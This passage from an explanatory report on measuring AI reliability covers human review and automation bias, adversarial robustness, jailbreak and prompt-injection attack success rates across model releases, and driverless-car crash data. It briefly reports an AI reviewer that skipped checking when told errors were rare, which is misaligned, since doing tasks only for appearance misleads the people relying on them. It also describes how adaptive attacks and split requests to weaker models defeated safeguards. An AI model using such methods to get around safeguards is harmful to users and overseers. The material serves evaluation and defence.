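Measured correction rates vary widely. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, an 88% reduction. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Even when they noticed a problem, they often did not change their own ratings. They revised 21% of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

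Reviewers who expect few errors may check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. When told the true error rate, 30%, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. The model's instructions included the cost of checking, so this shows how a reviewer who weighs costs might behave, rather than how people do. But people have a related weakness called the low-prevalence effect. They are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it is rare.

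A wrong AI suggestion may also mislead the reviewer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some deliberately false. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

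Suppose the AI's suggestions are wrong in 5% of cases. A very experienced radiologist with these accuracies would be wrong in 54.5% of those cases, so both would be wrong in 2.7% of all cases. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the radiologist's overall error rate of 19.5% would predict only 1.0%.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on automated advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, although the radiologists were doing their own jobs.

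People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias at 9.0% among the American public and 3.9% among West Point cadets, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. In the formula, those rejections raise w, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer turns into errors.

### Reducing joint failures

A checker is most useful when it has information the first component lacked. Pan and colleagues warn that an extra agent with no new information only reprocesses the same evidence and may lose details. For example, a second agent that reads only the first one's report of a refund can repeat its mistake, but if it checks the bank record, it can see whether the money moved.

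People and models both have particular trouble with missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71 and all the reviewers together found 93, although Litvak did not measure false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. *For the record* notes that clinicians may also find omissions hard to spot. For allergies, a program could check for omissions by comparing each note with the patient's allergy list.

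A different method can also help if it fails on different cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. Checking an invoice's total with ordinary arithmetic is a clearer change of method, but it can't detect a wrong customer name.

Two components can also stop the system when they disagree, though this works only where stopping is safe. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway software that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. If each component fails on 1% of tasks and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, the system would stop on about 1.4% of tasks and make an undetected error on at most 0.3%.

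Reviewers can make their checks more independent by recording their own answer before they see the AI's. Hiding misleading cues may work better than warning reviewers about them. *Counting the Bandages* cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading descriptions restored fault detection, while warnings did not.

To measure joint failure, testers should run both components on the same tasks and count how often both fail, only one fails, and neither fails. The share of failures that overlap can mislead. When Bhardwaj and colleagues switched the second agent to the smaller Mistral model, joint failures became more common, but the overlap fell from 90% to 74% because the weaker model often failed alone.

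By the rule of three, showing that two components fail together on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks takes about 30,000 tasks with no joint failure. For this reason, Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could verify that failures are independent in extremely reliable software. Fitting a statistical model to smaller samples isn't a safe substitute. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a simulation in which the model assumed the wrong pattern of dependence. Its lower bound on reliability was meant to hold in 95% of trials, but it held in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and 1% of trials with 2,000.

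A company can test human reviewers as it tests AI judges, by planting errors at a realistic rate and counting how many the reviewers correct. It can also have other experts recheck a random sample of approved outputs without seeing the first decision. If they find 15 errors in 1,000 approved invoices, the final error rate is about 1.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 2.5%. That figure includes both the errors the reviewers missed and those they introduced, so the company doesn't need to assume anything about whether the AI's errors and the reviewers' errors are independent.

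## Accuracy under attack

Suppose an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in a message only if they are laid out in a way that occurs in one ordinary message in a million. An attacker who discovers the layout can use it in every message, and the assistant will fail every time.

Zhao's sum of P(x) × F(x) multiplies the frequency of each input, P, by the system's chance of failing on it, F. An attacker changes P but leaves F unchanged. If the attacker can send any input and knows which one is worst, the chance of failure is the largest value of F rather than its average, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is poor evidence of security. Ordinary rewording and distribution shift also change the inputs, but nobody chooses those changes to cause failures.

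### Defining adversarial accuracy

A threat model states what an attacker knows, may change and may try. For each test input x, it defines a set S(x) of permitted versions. If y is the correct answer and f(x′) is the system's answer to version x′, then

adversarial accuracy = share of test cases for which f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

A single wrong answer among the permitted versions is enough to fail the case.

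Researchers have studied accuracy under attack most in image classifiers. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Computers store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255, and under the usual rule the attacker may change every value by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of permitted versions can have 3,780 digits.

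Nobody can try every permitted change to an input, so testers run attacks, which are programs that search for a changed version the classifier gets wrong. If the attack finds one, the classifier has failed that case. If it doesn't, a better search might still find one. Accuracy against a particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy. Certification gives a lower bound by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer.

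Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 pictures.

| Test | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No changes | 900 |
| A quick attack | 600 |
| The quick attack and a stronger one | 480 |
| Correct answer proved safe from every permitted change | 350 |

Adversarial accuracy on these pictures is between 35% and 48%. A developer who ran only the quick attack would report 60%. For 130 pictures, nobody knows whether a successful attack exists. Finding out would take a better attack or a better proof, and testing more pictures would not help.

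Failed attacks are weaker evidence than ordinary tests that find no failures. Three thousand such tests put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, but only because they are drawn at random from the same distribution as future use. Three thousand failed attacks give no such bound, since the next attacker may use a method the testers never tried.

### Certification by randomised smoothing

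Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn an ordinary classifier into one with a provable guarantee. The new classifier makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and has the original classifier label them all. Its answer is the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c).

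A small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the copies then land where copies of the original picture could also have landed, so the vote can't change much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, R is 0.64.

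The classifier estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the rule of three puts p above 99.7% with 95% confidence, and R is about 1.4.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of answers as correct under any change shorter than 0.5. This threat model is narrow, since a change of that length, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each colour value by a third of one step out of 255. The proof also does not cover an attacker who rotates the photograph or puts a large sticker on the object. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work on certifying regions of other shapes and several negative results about what smoothing can achieve.

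### How stronger tests broke published defences

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each colour value would affect the classifier's output. Some defences conceal this information without making the classifier harder to fool. For example, rounding every colour value before classification makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The attack then has no direction to follow, although small changes to the image can still fool the classifier.

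*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but seven relied on concealed gradients, and the researchers developed attacks that got around this. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), defences can conceal gradients by making them incorrect or impossible to calculate, by adding randomness to them, or by passing the input through so many steps that the gradients shrink to nothing or explode.

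Researchers then looked for warning signs that a defence only appeared robust. One strong sign, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that attacks succeed without access to the network's internals but fail with it. Extra information should not make an attacker weaker, so the attacks with access are probably not working properly. It became common to check a defence for five such signs and, if it had none, to conclude that its robustness was real. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warned that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence can pass the check and still be weak.

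Another response was to test every defence the same way. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results from late 2020, for changes of up to 8 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Best defence | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Second-best defence | 89.48% | 62.76% |
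| Ordinary model with no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Four published defences on the list scored below 2% under AutoAttack, and two of these had appeared at leading conferences. Robustness also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. The second-best defence got 10.5% of them wrong, while the ordinary model with the same network design got 5.2% wrong, so a user whom nobody attacks would be better off with the ordinary model.

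Progress since then has been slow. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces later rows of the leaderboard, where the best entry from 2023 has 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. By July 2026, the leaderboard had 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

Recent figures for ImageNet are lower, even though the usual limit there is only 4 steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust models on 1,000 photographs. Eleven of the models classified 70–79% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only 39–54% under AutoAttack. Each of the eleven scored 2 to 6 percentage points higher under a simpler attack, PGD100. One model also scored higher than another under PGD100 (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%), although the second gap is only seven photographs and could be chance.

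Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on accuracy under attack. In an adaptive evaluation, testers study how a defence works and design an attack to defeat it. RobustBench's maintainers consider such evaluations valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise, so they use a fixed attack and restrict the kinds of model they accept.

### Defences for language models

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read while doing a task for someone else, such as a web page or an email. An attacker can write anything in either case, so there is no clear set of permitted changes like the 8-step rule.

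In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against these attacks, adapting the attacks to each defence. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. Their programs repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack. They also held an online competition with more than 500 people. The programs succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two defences that add text to the prompt, the success rate was as low as 1% with a fixed list of attacks and above 95% with adaptive attacks. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant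 of four filters, which are separate models that screen for attacks, let through 71% of attacks.

Knowing the design helped the attacker but was not essential. Against one defence that depended partly on a hidden prompt, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. On a selected set of scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer who tests only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate a defence. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an input that causes a model to make an error may cause an automatic judge to make one too.

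These results show that the original figures were far too optimistic, but not that the defences are useless. The researchers deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break, so a defence counts as broken whether defeating it takes a minute of computing or a day. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Readers also can't use the percentages to rank the defences, because the tests differed between them.

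### Success by number of attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for ordinary errors. A developer could truthfully say that a system with a 1% success rate per attempt blocks 99% of attacks, but an attacker would have a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and over 99% within 500.

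Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. The table compares prompt injection figures for three Anthropic models with the formula's predictions. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from Anthropic's July 2026 system card. In the last two tests, the model operates a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards.

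| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | Success within that number | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances because some situations are much easier to attack than others. The Opus 5 test had 14 scenarios with 200 attempts in each, or 2,800 in all. About 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The overall success rate was about 0.54%, but it was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios.

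Attempts can also depend on one another. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and can reuse an attack once it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If the agents reading those inboxes run on the same model, they may all fail together.

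That system card, from September 2026, gives attack success rates on a benchmark of prompt injections collected from public competitions. For Fable 5.1, the rate was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. For Opus 5, it was 4.8% for 15 attempts, and the best result for another company's model was 9.2%. Only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs, too few to show whether they cluster in particular scenarios.

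The attack success rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, although the model itself had not changed. In July, Anthropic had reported 2.0% for 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic was running its models with filters that pass some requests to an older model.

### The time it takes to break a safeguard

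Testers can also record how long it takes to break a safeguard. This looks like a security version of mean time between failures (MTBF), measured in hours of an attacker's work instead of hours of operation.

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems and found vulnerabilities in every one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

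The times vary greatly between systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (its testers who act as attackers), gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models from different companies. The institute's report adds that jailbreaks are often much easier to find for requests outside biology, so a long time for one kind of request is little evidence about the others. In 2026 the same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

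Seven hours is not a mean time between failures (MTBF), because breaks do not occur at a steady rate. A jailbreak may take seven hours to discover, but reusing it takes seconds, and the discoverer can share it. The expert achieved the ten-minute result by using a weakness that was already public. But if the developer fixes the weakness, the next search is against a different system.

The time also depends on the attacker's skill and tools. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. But in February 2026 it announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Such a method requires less expertise and more computing power, so a figure in expert hours may soon be out of date.

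A single measurement would be imprecise even if the rate were constant. Under the exponential model, one break after seven hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average time to a break of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours.

A search that finds nothing has similar limits. Anthropic's September card reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If such jailbreaks were found at a constant rate, the rule of three would put the average time to find one at at least 25 hours. A better-informed team might need much less time.

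The result also depends on what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs never got a complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions its testers got one by combining harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 with work from a weaker model. Anthropic does not count these sessions as safeguard failures, because its policy allows the individual requests and it expects weaker models to produce comparable results unaided. A company worried about being hacked might care more about whether the attacker got a working exploit.

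### Using the figures to compare systems

Figures from attacks can still be useful for comparing systems. Makers of safes advertise how many minutes a safe withstands a skilled tester with specified tools. This rating helps buyers choose a safe, though it isn't the average time between burglaries. Similarly, if the same attacker, with the same number of attempts, succeeds less often after a developer adds a safeguard, the safeguard probably helps against that kind of attack.

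Anthropic compared old and new safeguards for models that browse the web. It gave the same adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment against four models. The new safeguards cut the attacker's success rate from 10.7% to 2.0% for Sonnet 4 and from 7.6% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5. For all four models, the rate fell to about a fifth of its previous level. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but estimating the number of future victims from the 1.4% figure would require knowing how many people will attack, how often and how skilfully.

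Direct comparisons are also necessary because a model's general ability is a poor guide to its security. The UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards.

But a comparison may hold only for the attacker used in it. Anthropic's September card gives results for two versions of Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 coding scenarios. These are the results without extra protection against prompt injection.

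| Model | Older attacker: successful attempts | Older attacker: scenarios broken | Newer attacker: successful attempts | Newer attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% with the older attacker to over 90% with the newer one. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the newer one. Sonnet 5 did best against both, which is stronger evidence of robustness than either result alone.

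Anthropic argues that this test is unusually favourable to the attacker, which practised on the same scenarios and got many attempts. A real attacker seldom knows the target so well, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This is a good reason not to read either 90.93% or 2.68% as the chance of a successful attack in ordinary use, since the older attacker, which produced the 2.68%, had also practised on those scenarios.

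The comparison is also complicated because filters in the newer test passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on a response from Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those may have been different kinds of request, so they don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. Customers get the whole system, including the older model, so the 56.87% is the relevant figure for a setup without the extra protection. With that protection, it fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

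The source of the attacks can also bias a comparison. People who try to break a particular model tailor their attacks to it, so that model tends to look worse than others when testers reuse the attacks. Anthropic therefore excluded models targeted in the competitions from its September benchmark results. For its browser test, it developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards on, in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, but an attacker who developed attacks against Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

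Repeating a comparison with each release can reveal a decline in security, if readers notice it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. Anthropic had published the results, but the analysts criticised the company for putting them under a reassuring headline.

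## Crash and failure records of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the largest public record of failures by a learned system in ordinary use. Companies must report the cars' crashes to the US government, and one company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven with no human driver. Readers can use that distance to calculate a crash rate. They can't calculate a failure rate from lists of AI agent incidents, which don't include how much the agents were used.

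### How many miles it takes

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars must travel to show that they do better. If nobody dies, the zero-failure formula gives

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

for 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years.

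Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. Let H be the human death rate per mile and λ the car's lower rate. Over n miles, the car should cause (H − λ)n fewer deaths than human drivers would, but chance moves its own total by about √(λn). For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the difference must be 2.49 times as large as that chance variation. Solving for n gives

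n = λ × (2.49 / (H − λ))².

A car that is 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that it is safer. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing an improvement in those rates takes fewer miles.

| Aim (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
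|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. But a large commercial fleet collects miles quickly. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months, and 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

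A large improvement is easier to detect. If driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would have an 87% chance of showing that they were safer.

### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

When crashes were too rare to compare, many people compared disengagements instead. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode, often because the safety driver takes over. California required companies to report their disengagements and mileage.

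The disengagement rate depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Suppose two companies test identical cars, and one tells its drivers to take over whenever a cyclist comes near, while the other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely. The first will report more disengagements, although its testing is more cautious. A company can also lower its rate by choosing easier roads. And if a car runs a stop sign and the driver doesn't react, the company has no disengagement to report.

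Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 California disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo drove the farthest, so it had the lowest disengagement rate despite having the most disengagements. Pony AI had the fewest disengagements, but its rate was nearly three times Waymo's.

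Pan and colleagues first estimated the trends with a Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently at a rate set by the mileage and the month. The variance of a monthly count then equals its mean, so a count expected to be nine would typically vary by about three. Waymo's counts had twice the expected variance, and Pony AI's had three times. This excess variance, called overdispersion, could arise because disengagements cluster in certain months, or because a company changes its routes or fleet.

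The usual correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of the excess, which raises the standard error of Waymo's trend from 0.011 to 0.016. Before the correction, the 95% interval ran from a 4.2% monthly fall to a 0.1% rise, which is borderline evidence of improvement. The corrected interval runs from a 5.1% monthly fall to a 1.0% rise, which over the two years is compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a 27% rise. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained distinguishable from zero.

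Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. They also warn against adding the number of disengagements to the number of collisions, which are rarer and more severe, without a model of how much worse a collision is.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets with those expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts in the table are derived from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The table's intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rates, because those rates are based on far more driving.

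| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. The number of serious crashes may rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that confirms its severity.

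Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers found similar reductions over shorter distances. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) found that injury crashes were 80% less frequent than for human drivers over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found statistically significant reductions in all three outcomes. Collisions between vehicles at intersections contributed most to the reduction, with injury crashes down 96% (interval 87% to 99%).

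The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. In the June 2026 data, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Building the human benchmark

The human rate comes mainly from police reports and state estimates of miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) considers comparisons that account for mileage stronger evidence than raw crash counts, but notes that they still depend on how researchers build the benchmark. Waymo makes several adjustments.

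- **Vehicles and roads.** The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leaves out freeways.
- **Location within a city.** Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by how much its own cars drive there.
- **Unreported crashes.** Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. It makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.
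- **Unit.** Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, since a collision between two human drivers adds two drivers' miles to the denominator. Nationally there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower number would make them look about 1.8 times as bad as they should.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is the easiest to check. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes per mile.

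Because the human benchmark is adjusted for location, it can change when Waymo's routes change. The benchmark injury rate fell from 3.91 per million miles in Waymo's previous release, which covered driving up to March 2026, to 3.77 in June. San Francisco's fell from 7.25 to 6.71. Comparing Waymo's results over time therefore requires its own crash rate as well as the percentage reduction.

### Criticisms and replies

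Waymo chose the methods and employs the researchers, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, published one in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes.

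TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. There were only 64 Waymo crashes, so the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, which is still a large difference. But IIHS also relied on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports, so the analysis was checked by someone outside Waymo while the raw data was not. Waymo lists IIHS among its research partners.

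IIHS's results differed by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own June 2026 figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco results can be correct because they cover different periods and outcomes and use different benchmarks, but readers would get very different impressions depending on which one they saw.

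Driverless car companies report far more minor crashes than people do. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites federal records of 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but these include any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. IIHS examined 736 crashes from all companies and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to report. Comparing every contact by a Waymo car with police-reported human crashes would therefore be unfair to Waymo. Injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare.

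The average-driver benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Critics cited by Infobae argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody publishes the mileage of sober, attentive drivers.

Insurance data partly address the critics' objections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human drivers, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of the newest vehicles. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the gap. Emergency braking alone is unlikely to explain it either, because by Waymo's account it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car strikes the one ahead, and these are only about a quarter of all crashes. But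 neither comparison shows how Waymo's cars would compare with careful human drivers.

Waymo's results apply to surface streets in cities with little snow. They can't be extended to freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a separate comparison. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo would therefore look worse than it should if its cars drove mostly at night, and better if they avoided driving then.

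A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to be hurt, which makes injury crashes less likely. Waymo replies that it also counts injured people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%, so empty cars probably explain little of the reduction.

**Software changes.** The 271.3 million miles combine many software versions, and an old record may not apply after an update. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting them would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. A rough comparison of the last two releases shows about 27 new injury crashes over 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March. The 95% interval for the newer rate is about 0.35 to 0.77, so the apparent improvement may be chance. The human benchmark also fell, so Waymo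 may have driven more on safer streets. The newer rate is clearly still well below the human injury rate, but a single quarter is too short to show whether an update made the cars somewhat better or worse.

### Injuries and deaths

There is now strong evidence of a reduction in injuries for Waymo's cars on the streets where they operate. The reduction is several times larger than the adjustments could plausibly explain, and it appears in crash reports, insurance claims and the IIHS analysis. Researchers can't calculate other companies' driverless crash rates without mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo had published it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often the cars crash.

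The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost exactly match the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation applies only if there were no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove off. Waymo's benchmark comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

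If that were the only death, Waymo's rate would be 0.37 per 100 million miles, with an upper 95% bound of about 1.75. If each of the three crashes in Waymo's most serious category killed one person, the rate would be 1.1, with an upper bound of 2.9. The national rate of 1.09 is below both upper bounds, so the record doesn't show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

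Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths, and does not report them separately. Its rate of serious crashes, which include any deaths, is 95% below the human benchmark, so fewer deaths would not be surprising. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of human crashes can't reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

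### Repeated failures behind a good average

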